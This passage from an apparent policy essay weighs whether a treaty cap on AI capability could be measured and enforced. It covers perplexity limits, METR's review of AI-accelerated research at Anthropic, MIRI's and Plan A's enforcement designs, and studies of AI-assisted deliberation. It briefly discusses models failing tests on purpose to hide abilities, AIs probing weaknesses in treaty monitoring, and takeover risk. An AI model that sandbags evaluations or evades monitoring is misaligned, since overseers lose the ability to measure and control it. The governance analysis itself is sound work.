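| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
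| o1 | 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| First model with major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | – |
| Pachocki's next window | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | – |

One attraction of the measure is that companies can predict it. Before GPT-4 was ready, OpenAI trained a series of smaller models, none of which used more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. It then fitted a curve to their scores, as its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes:

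L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and b is negative, so the loss falls as compute rises. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. With good enough predictions, a company could know before starting a training run whether the finished model would break a limit.

The last term, c, is a floor. Some text, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, can't be predicted with any amount of compute. Nobody knows where the floor lies for OpenAI's test. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than half of the remaining avoidable error if the floor were 0.65, but only about 13 percent if it were 0.30. So the size of a fall on this scale doesn't show how much better the model has become.

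Human performance can't provide a reference point either. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small models predict the next token better than people do. By this measure, AI passed human level years ago, well before it could give useful advice. The measure is useful for comparing a new model with an old one, but any limit set on it has to be based on what earlier models turned out to be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

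### What a perplexity limit would have missed

If governments had set a limit of 0.90 in 2023, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 would all have been legal, although o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index. On Epoch AI's similar index, that is about a year and a half of progress at the frontier. GPT-4.5 would have been illegal, even though it was less capable than o1. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet likewise scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

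Testers measure log-perplexity before post-training. o1 and o3 learned to reason during post-training through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that log-perplexity doesn't depend on this stage at all. A model's score also doesn't improve if it reasons in writing before it answers. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, although the models came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training, and a limit on log-perplexity would not have prevented it.

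Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress such a limit would stop today in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its log-perplexity and release date. Among models with equal log-perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The ratio is 52 percent, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent, so a limit would have removed about half of the progress.

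Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies, especially if a limit led them to put all their effort into post-training. If it did, five years under a fixed limit would add about 35 points, more than the gap between GPT-4o and o3. An advisor's ability would then change a lot during a pause that is supposed to hold it constant.

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, raise a more serious worry in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), written with Westover. They think it plausible that existing models already predict text well enough for post-training alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then probably build still more capable AI despite the limit.

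Kaplan also thinks that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers possibly more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training exercises for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan's view conflicts with draganover's argument that better prediction is the greater threat to monitoring. Both may be right, in which case limiting either stage would shift the danger to the other.

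In 2026 the two measures diverged in the opposite direction. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity across 13 OpenAI models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Capability indexes showed no similar change in trend. To explain the gap, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use extra writing when they work on a problem, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

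*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, gives a simpler explanation, which is that log-perplexity fell suddenly because OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining and the improvements it had accumulated in that time all arrived together. If so, the fast decline may not last. More important for a cap, log-perplexity did not track the pace of ability gains. It barely changed while abilities rose quickly, then fell quickly while abilities rose at their usual pace.

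### Can anyone compare the scores?

A common limit also requires different companies' scores to be comparable, and at present they aren't, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model's total error over a passage is 91. If the company divides the passage into 100 tokens, the score is 0.91. If it uses longer tokens and gets only 90, the score is 1.01, although the model has predicted the same text equally well. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, considers this a serious obstacle to any shared threshold. The problem may affect even OpenAI's own chart, since the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers suspect that the figures don't correct for this.

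A fairly simple solution to this problem is to divide the total error by something that doesn't depend on the company, such as the number of characters. Ivanov adjusted his figures so that the division into tokens made no difference.

The test text is harder to agree on. OpenAI uses its own private code, which it keeps out of training, and Anthropic also uses its own code. Kaplan therefore thinks the two companies' scores can be compared by how steeply they fall, but not directly. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact. He also points out that recent models train on more code, so they would do better on a code test even if they had improved at nothing else. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares models on ten sets of exam-style questions instead of by loss, because the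 models had learned from different bodies of text.

Larsen and his co-authors reply that a competent third party could easily build one test set for everyone. Ivanov's results offer some support. He used nine sets of text, grouped into web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, and his main result hardly changed from one group to another. Scores on individual sets agreed less closely, which suggests a shared test should be large and varied. It would also have to stay secret, or companies could train on it.

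Deliberate cheating is harder to deal with, because under a cap a company gains by scoring badly. Larsen et al. imagine a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. The first Z in the test would make its log-perplexity infinite, yet the model could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones, and some changes would be hard to classify as cheating or legitimate. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which could worsen its score on a test of predicting one.

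The same incentive would affect benchmarks and measurements of task length, since a model can fail a test on purpose. Auditors would have to try to bring out hidden abilities with extra training and review the company's training methods and data. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover still think that a limit on log-perplexity would do more good than harm as part of a wider set of rules. Kaplan also favours several measurements over one. Neither proposal converts its measurements into human terms, so people who wanted a cap at human level would have to do so themselves. They could compare an existing model's advice with that of experts in the fields that matter for the deliberation, then forbid any model that did better on those comparisons. "Human level" would then mean the level of a particular model on particular tasks, and inspectors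 would test again when a model crossed the limits on compute or log-perplexity.

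## Could the cap be held once it was set?

Even if governments agreed on a ceiling and on tests that show when a model has reached it, they would still have to keep AI below the ceiling for years while researchers learned to do more with the same chips. A company can make its AI more capable without training a larger model by finding better algorithms, adding more post-training, letting the model think for longer, running more copies of it, or using AI for AI research.

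### How a fixed limit loosens

Better algorithms are the easiest of these to put into numbers. Let C be the most training compute that the law allows, and suppose that each year's methods need only 1/g as much compute as last year's to produce an equally good model. After t years, a training run at the limit is worth

C × gᵗ

by the standards of the year in which governments set the limit. If g is 3, then after five years a legal run does the work of one 3⁵, or 243, times larger.

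The 3 is only an illustration, though the forecast by Genewein and colleagues gives a rough idea of the range. The fourfold yearly fall in costs that they expect comes from better chips and better methods together. Better chips don't help anyone get around a limit that counts operations, so the part that comes from methods should be somewhat less than 4. (Their figure is for running AI, and training may differ.)

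| Yearly gain from methods (g) | Effective compute after five years | Years until methods are 100 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32C | 6.6 |
| 3 | 243C | 4.2 |
| 4 | 1,024C | 3.3 |

The last column matters for MIRI's draft agreement, which prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and leaves those below 10²², a hundredth of that limit, unregulated. If g is 3, then after a little more than four years an unregulated run would produce a model as good as the best the agreement permits at the start. A run at the upper limit would by then be equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, about 25 times MIRI's figure for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025. To hold effective compute constant, governments would have to divide the limit by g every year.

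In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect models trained at the upper limit on compute to be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement takes effect, so they would restrict algorithmic research as well as compute.

Reasoning models, which came from post-training and extra thinking time, account for the acceleration that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found on three of four measures. Inspectors can count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but a limit on training doesn't cover inference compute. With a hundred times as many chips, a company could run ten times as many copies of an approved model and let each think ten times as long.

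Research automation could speed up all the others, because AI can look for better algorithms, write exercises for post-training and make models cheaper to run. This would raise g in the formula. If AI made methods improve twice as fast, each year would bring two years' gains, so a g of 3 would become 9. Five years at that rate would turn C into about 59,000C.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

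The best evidence on research automation comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal records, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees, but they didn't try the models themselves.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that the company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

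The estimate is uncertain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's main analysis found scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's team said that neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised it.

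The cause of the speed-up is also uncertain. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026, although Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the share. In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Faster work may not speed up research by the same amount, because a researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon still has to wait for the results, and all ten may fail.

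The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), attributes less of the change to AI. The thread points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that nobody attributed it to AI doing the research. Anthropic may have had the same speed-up a year later. If so, the speed-up is a single jump and won't keep compounding.

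Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR overlooked the computing power that Anthropic uses for experiments, as distinct from training its main models. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, one of Plan A's authors, in which L is research labour, human or AI, and K is compute for research:

software progress ∝ L⁰·⁵⁵ × K⁰·⁴⁵

If research compute stays fixed, labour has to grow about 3.5-fold to double the pace of progress. But a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to buy them more compute. If labour and compute both double, the pace of progress doubles, whereas doubling labour alone would make it only 1.46 times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI is responsible for less than half of the acceleration, and he sees this as a reason to favour rules that limit research compute. By the same formula, such rules would slow research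 without stopping it. A hundredfold increase in AI labour would still make progress nearly 13 times faster with compute fixed.

A cap that limits compute would be harder to hold if AI progress could keep accelerating with compute fixed. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces more capable AI. He takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. A doubling without a shortage of compute means that compute is not yet a tight constraint, but it could become one later. Some algorithms may also help only in larger training runs, which a cap would forbid.

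AI also remains weaker at the parts of research that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So AI can accelerate research well before it reaches human level in every area. A cap that allowed expert-level AI in every field would allow much better AI researchers than the models METR studied.

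The assessment was also a rehearsal for enforcing a cap. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, and METR used the figures there to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After METR published its findings, Cotra judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had also crossed the main threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the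 main threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Anthropic had invited METR in, and METR's evaluators still couldn't narrow the answer beyond a range of 1.3 to 3. Treaty inspectors might have to get an answer from an unwilling company. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Treaty inspectors would face the same difficulty, since the evidence that a company is breaking the cap may also show others how to break it.

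### Is human level a harder place to stop?

Michael Dickens, who wants to pause AI as soon as possible, argued in July 2026 that pausing at human level would be harder than pausing now. He gave four reasons.

AI of human ability would be worth a lot of money, so companies would have a strong motive to continue developing it and their lobbyists would fight a pause. Investors have already bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to the Associated Press article "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (November 2026).

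His next reason is that AI able to speed up safety research could also speed up research on making AI more capable, and would probably help that research more because its progress is easier to measure. Such AI would also make secret research harder to catch. If AI research that now takes a team of people with doctorates could later be done by one person in a garage with a good model, inspectors would have far more places to look.

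Dickens also doubts that developers would pause at the right time, as some people hope the more careful companies will do by staying ahead and then using their lead to work on safety at the last minute. Those companies would be weighing a certain loss of profit against an uncertain catastrophe, and could easily persuade themselves that it was safe to continue a little longer. He notes that this applies mainly to a company or country that pauses alone. A treaty would leave the decision to governments, though they might deceive themselves in the same way.

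AI that can replace human labour would change society in ways nobody can foresee, so a plan made before those changes may no longer fit by the time it begins. 80,000 Hours says that even the slowdown in Plan A would be "bewildering, materially abundant, and socially chaotic all at once".

Dickens himself gives an important argument on the other side. The public already dislikes AI and would dislike it much more if it took people's jobs. That anger could create enough political will to outweigh the money. He hopes it will, but doesn't think this is a reason to wait.

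Dickens's point about research seems the strongest, because METR found the speed-up where he would expect it, on tasks whose results people can easily check. But that finding makes pausing now less different from pausing at human level. AI was already speeding up research by late 2026, so a government that paused AI development now would still face some of the problems he hopes to avoid by stopping early.

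People who are more hopeful about pausing late reply that more capable AI could help enforce the pause. A treaty would generate more code and records from data centres than human inspectors could read. One reviewer of Plan A, who largely endorses it, expects AI to help little with enforcement when the deal begins but much more later on. The scenario also includes reliable lie detectors, which would let a government prove it was keeping its promises. The reviewer puts the chance of getting them in time at about 70 percent. However, the scenario's lie detectors for AI become reliable only in 2037, seven years after research restarts. The reviewer also thinks AI may become good enough to enforce a near-ban on research only a modest time before it is too late for a ban to help.

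Davidson worries that a government planning to break the deal could use millions of expert-level AIs to search for weaknesses in the monitoring. He suggests making every country's AIs refuse such work, but concedes that this is tricky because the people who strengthen a monitoring system also have to look for its weaknesses.

### MIRI's design: count the chips and ban the research

MIRI's draft agreement relies on a physical fact about AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues describe how a coalition could use this:

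1. The United States and China form an executive council, which other powerful states may join later, and a technical body coordinates the restrictions.
2. Intelligence agencies and police find the AI chips that already exist. They follow supply chains, require owners to report what they have, look for unusual electricity use, carry out inspections and listen to whistleblowers. The coalition then gathers the chips in monitored facilities.
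3. Inspectors track every new chip from the factory so that nobody can smuggle it out of the system.
4. Monitors check whether the chips are running existing models, which is allowed, or training new ones. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and supervision, and a larger one is illegal.
5. Members prohibit research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to find violations.
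6. The coalition controls exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and puts pressure on countries that refuse to cooperate through sanctions and visa bans. If necessary, it disrupts their projects.

The cap can hold only if nearly every country takes part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without the other countries, the pause might last a couple of years.

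Step 5, which deals with the factor g, is probably the hardest to enforce. An idea for a better algorithm can be sent in an email, so it is much easier to hide than a data centre, which uses a lot of electricity. The reviewer of Plan A, writing about Plan S, thinks that slowing AI research tenfold would take fairly massive and intrusive surveillance, because the boundary between legitimate and forbidden research would be fuzzy. MIRI's ban would require policing the same boundary.

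Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their design was technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it then, but said that advances in AI could weaken it. They want to halt progress before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. Governments could use the same methods to enforce a cap at human level if they raised the thresholds, but the research ban would then be much weaker, because anyone with access to a general AI advisor allowed under the cap would also have a capable assistant for illegal research.

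### Plan A's design: show everyone the research and keep a weapon ready

Plan A doesn't try to keep algorithms secret, because its authors expect them to spread anyway. According to *Executive summary*, a digest of the plan, the deal begins with a halt during which each country declares its computing infrastructure and inspectors check that data centres are running only existing models.

Once training resumes, the duty to publish covers the main training data centres but not those that serve customers, according to 80,000 Hours. Firms can look for new algorithms but must disclose them, and the participating countries decide which are too dangerous to use. The countries try to get most of their progress from larger training runs, whose size they can measure, and to keep algorithms from advancing too fast.

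*Total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as the main way governments would decide on their rules. If they can all see what a technique does, they have common evidence to argue from. But a critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that it is only half a deal, because it explains in detail how governments would see all the computing power but gives them no procedure for making decisions about it.

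A commenter on the plan imagined how the cap could shift without anyone clearly cheating. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use, and the lenient national regulator approves it. Academics in other countries notice that the AI also seems smarter, although the standard tests show no improvement. They write to the American regulator, which is busy with complaints about bias in a European model, persuasiveness in a Brazilian one and a data centre that is harming fish.

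Secret projects are the other danger. In a reply reproduced in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the plan's defenders argue that such a project would struggle to stay hidden. It couldn't easily use the legal expert-level AIs for its research, because monitors would watch what those AIs were doing. That monitoring is hard to reconcile with the promise of privacy for customers. Even a government that had skilfully diverted chips before the deal would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had when the deal began.

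Published algorithms would reduce that handicap. If methods improved threefold a year and the secret project could use all of them, it would make up for a factor of 30 in about three years. At 1.5-fold a year, it would need more than eight. Matching the leading companies of 2030 wouldn't give it superintelligence, and some techniques work only at a scale a hidden project couldn't reach. Still, Plan A's openness makes it very important for governments to slow algorithmic progress.

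In the plan, the threat to destroy data centres if the deal collapses is called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the chips there would stop unless China kept sending them an encrypted message to continue. China's data centres would be in Canada, and their chips would need the same kind of message from the United States.

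### What if the deal breaks down?

Davidson's main objection is that the cap would make a breakdown far more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures of dry wood to help study the fire.

Software progress slows from about 2030, but chips keep accumulating. Davidson takes the growth rates from one of the plan's supplements. Compute grows about fivefold a year at first and then more slowly, so the world has roughly 100 times as much by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Two such increases make it 25 times faster, and four make it about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033, or less than a day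 in 2040. (With the lowest and highest growth rates that the supplement allows for the later years, the 2040 figure ranges from about 240 to 1,600.)

Banned algorithms would also accumulate, because companies would have published them before governments banned them, and a country that broke the deal could adopt them all at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try exceeding the cap, and each would know that another might do so first.

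One reader, in the discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong, doubts that so much speed is possible. If an experiment takes a week, researchers must wait a week for the result, however many chips they own. If even a twentieth of that year were unavoidable waiting, the explosion would take at least 18 days. Another reader argues that AI learns deep new skills only when a company trains its next model, and that fast thinking doesn't make up for slow learning. These objections make "less than a day" hard to believe, but they give little reassurance to a government that needs several days to detect a violation and decide how to respond.

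The plan's answer to Davidson is the threat to destroy the data centres. He thinks this threat could fail in three ways.

Governments might not detect a violation in time. Even if they caught it partway through, the violator could already have copied its models and new algorithms to another site.

If one power broke the cap, its rivals might be unable to destroy its data centres quickly enough. The cheating power could have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips and prepared troops to defend the sites. Enforcement gets harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres near China, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them if Europe broke the cap.

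Davidson worries most that leaders wouldn't go through with destroying a cheating rival's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects to be attacked in return. Here, a country that kept the deal would have to strike knowing that it would lose its own data centres. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheat could soon rebuild, and by then those would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and the pressure against blowing up most of the economy would be far greater.

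Carrying out the threat could even make China more likely to lose the race that followed. In the scenario, China has about half as much compute as the United States in 2040. But the threat doesn't apply to the chips each country keeps in storage from before the deal, and China's stored chips have only a tenth as much compute as the United States'.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a human. This would make the threat of bombing more credible, but it would also let AI systems make an enormous decision during a period meant for people to decide how much to trust them.

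The reviewer of Plan A isn't convinced that the speed of an intelligence explosion is a major source of risk. He expects the risk to depend more on how much people know about aligning AI when the explosion starts, and they would learn more every year that the deal lasted. If the deal broke down in 2038 instead of 2030, the explosion would be faster, but it would begin after eight more years of safety research. He adds that an explosion doesn't automatically run at the highest possible speed, because the people and AIs involved have some influence over it.

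Under Plan A, this knowledge would be public, so even a cheat would have it. But the cheat would also have to use it, and a government that expects to lose a race within weeks may skip any safety step that takes a few days. The reply is therefore most convincing if safety research produces methods that take almost no time, such as a standard way of training an honest AI, and much less convincing if each new model still needs months of study.

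The disagreement also depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Davidson accepts that if an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is coming anyway and is 99 percent likely to cause extinction, making it faster does little extra harm. If a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to avert. Lifland puts the risk of takeover in an outright race at 75 percent, so a faster race could add much less to his estimate than to that of someone who starts at 10 percent.

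Davidson tentatively prefers to begin the other way round, by banning new chips and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through software. Far fewer chips would then be available for a sudden race. But large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller, cleverer ones whose reasoning people can't read, and software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware. He isn't sure which course is safer overall, but a freeze on chips is easier to reverse. Governments could build more chips if they needed them, but would be very reluctant to destroy chips after building 10,000 times as many.

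Plan A needs the extra chips for rapid economic growth and vast amounts of AI safety research during the pause. A reflection period that used AI mainly for advice could work with far fewer chips, so its supporters have less reason to accept the risk Davidson describes. They could freeze both the number of chips and the ability of the models. That would mean slower growth and fewer advisors, and governments would still have to find a way to enforce a ban on better algorithms.

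## What would general advisors add that narrow tools could not?

A cap that allows general advisors is harder to maintain than one that allows only narrow tools, so supporters of the capped plan have to show that the advisors would improve the deliberation enough to be worth the extra risk. How much the advisors would add depends on the kind of work.

| Work | What a narrow tool can do | Where general ability seems necessary |
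|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Search, translate and summarise documents | Noticing that a fact from another field matters |
| Forecasting | Put a probability on a precisely worded event | Choosing which events to forecast, and judging vague or distant ones |
| Finding common ground | Draft a statement that most of a group will accept | Suggesting a deal that changes what the group is arguing about |
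| Spotting flaws in arguments | Check proofs, sums and quotations | Finding a hidden assumption in an argument that mixes law, science and ethics |
| Devising new options | Try out variations on a known design | Thinking of an arrangement that nobody has proposed |
| Moral and strategic judgement | Set out what people have already said | Nearly all of it |

### Facts and forecasts

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI "expert on tap" that answers people's questions during a debate. In one version, it draws only on documents that the organisers have checked for balance. A narrow tool could do that, but the organisers would have to know in advance which documents mattered. A debate about superintelligence might move from chip manufacturing to constitutional law, and a general advisor could point out other relevant subjects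 that the documents didn't cover.

More help from AI doesn't always make people more accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 fact-checking study, got its best results by using the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and asking people about the rest. Accuracy was 90.4 percent when those people worked without assistance and 90.7 percent when they saw the AI's search results and evidence. Showing them everything the AI had produced made them less accurate.

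Forecasting has changed faster. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult an AI assistant. Those with either of two advanced assistants were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than a control group, which had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. The researchers had designed one of the advanced assistants to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen, but it still helped. Without one unusual question, that assistant improved accuracy by 29 percent and the other advanced assistant by 41 percent. A survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), points out that the trial doesn't show why the assistants helped. People may think harder when they have something to argue with.

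By 2026, AI systems could forecast about as well as the best human forecasters with little human help. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since then. But Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) found a similar result on the forecasting platform Metaculus, where ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within the range of chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

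AI forecasting systems count as narrow tools because they do one job, but many are general models with extra software that searches for news and combines several predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) discusses an estimate that this software puts a system about nine months ahead of the general model it uses. A ban on general models would therefore also remove some of the best forecasting tools, unless governments let companies keep the models restricted to a single use.

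The questions in these contests have precise wording and known deadlines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as an open question whether AI forecasters would be as reliable on vaguer, longer-range questions. People deciding about superintelligence would mostly ask questions of that kind, such as whether their grandchildren could still reverse the decision, and no forecaster can build a track record on such questions before the decision has to be made.

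### Common ground

The best-known experiment in AI-assisted deliberation used a fairly narrow tool, the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built to write statements that a divided group could endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the tool with 5,734 people in Britain.

Each member of a small group privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election to choose the best. The members then privately criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

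To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, with a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. The others chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56 percent of the time. These mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a good diplomat.

The process also increased agreement, measured as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, by about eight percentage points on average. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. But views also converged when people preferred the human mediator's statement, so the private procedure may have contributed as much as the AI.

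Tessler and colleagues made a brief comparison that bears on the choice between tools and advisors. Their system used Chinchilla, a 2022 language model that they had trained further for this one task. It seemed to do better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer general model that they had only instructed to do the task. Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so even MIRI's strict limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow a tool of this kind, with official approval.

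Later studies give less reason to expect much from a general model as facilitator. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide a real charity budget of $7,200. Each round had five minutes of live discussion. One study compared three recent commercial models, and the other compared two styles of AI facilitation with no facilitation. The AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement. People preferred having them and said they felt more included, but the transcripts showed no fairer division of speaking time. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. The discussions were very short and the models were small, fast ones from 2025, so a longer discussion with a better model might go differently.

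Agreement may also be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's objection that a machine built to maximise consensus may work against the free exchange that Habermas cared about. It might be better to preserve some disagreements during a reflection period. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier tool with a more modest aim, which suggested rewordings to one person in a heated political conversation. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and neither changed their views on policy.

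### Arguments, options and judgement

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so if a group's opinions are ill-informed, the statement it writes for them may be too. Other tools can catch some errors. Tessler, Evans and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which AI-written criticism helped people find more flaws in summaries of texts. That task is fairly contained because each summary can be compared with the original text. An argument for permitting superintelligence could have every quotation right and still depend on an unstated assumption that a government would obey its own inspectors. A critic would have to know something about governments as well as AI to notice this.

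Recent results in mathematics show that AI can have original ideas when a computer can check them. But AI did badly when METR asked it to design evaluations, and designing evaluations resembles designing institutions more than proving theorems does. General advisors at human level might be about as good at devising new options as a capable civil servant, which would still be useful to groups that don't have one.

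Good advice may help most with strategy. Wei Dai, who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, thinks people are very bad at high-level strategy, such as deciding which problems humanity should work on. He expects companies to neglect this in favour of skills that help complete concrete tasks. Someone with a billion dollars to spend could ask a good enough advisor what else to do with the money, or what question to ask next. A narrow tool can't answer that, because it is only useful after someone has chosen the task.

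Dai's first choice is to pause AI and improve human intelligence. He made the remark while discussing what to do if no pause happened, and he doubts that decision-makers would recognise good advice or trust it. His remark still suggests what a general advisor would be for, though he doesn't support the capped plan.

Nobody has a comparable test of moral judgement. An AI could give the arguments for and against creating a trillion new minds, and might find one that philosophers had missed. Showing that its conclusion was better than theirs would be much harder.

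### People and AI together

People with AI advisors often fail to judge better than either would alone, contrary to what supporters of the plan expect. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. When the AI was the better of the two, adding a person tended to make the result worse, presumably because people overruled the AI when it was right.

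Most of that AI is now obsolete, but the pattern matters for where to set the cap. An advisor slightly worse than its user at the task would fit the conditions in which teams did well. An advisor as good as the best experts would be better than nearly everyone it advised, so people might rarely improve on its advice.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) studied teamwork with newer models by putting 78 people into 26 teams of three and giving 14 of the teams one of four language models. In those 14 teams, what people brought to the task predicted accuracy, but the models' benchmark scores didn't. With so few teams per model, the study could easily have missed a difference between models. Still, it suggests that educating the people who deliberate might help as much as upgrading their advisors.

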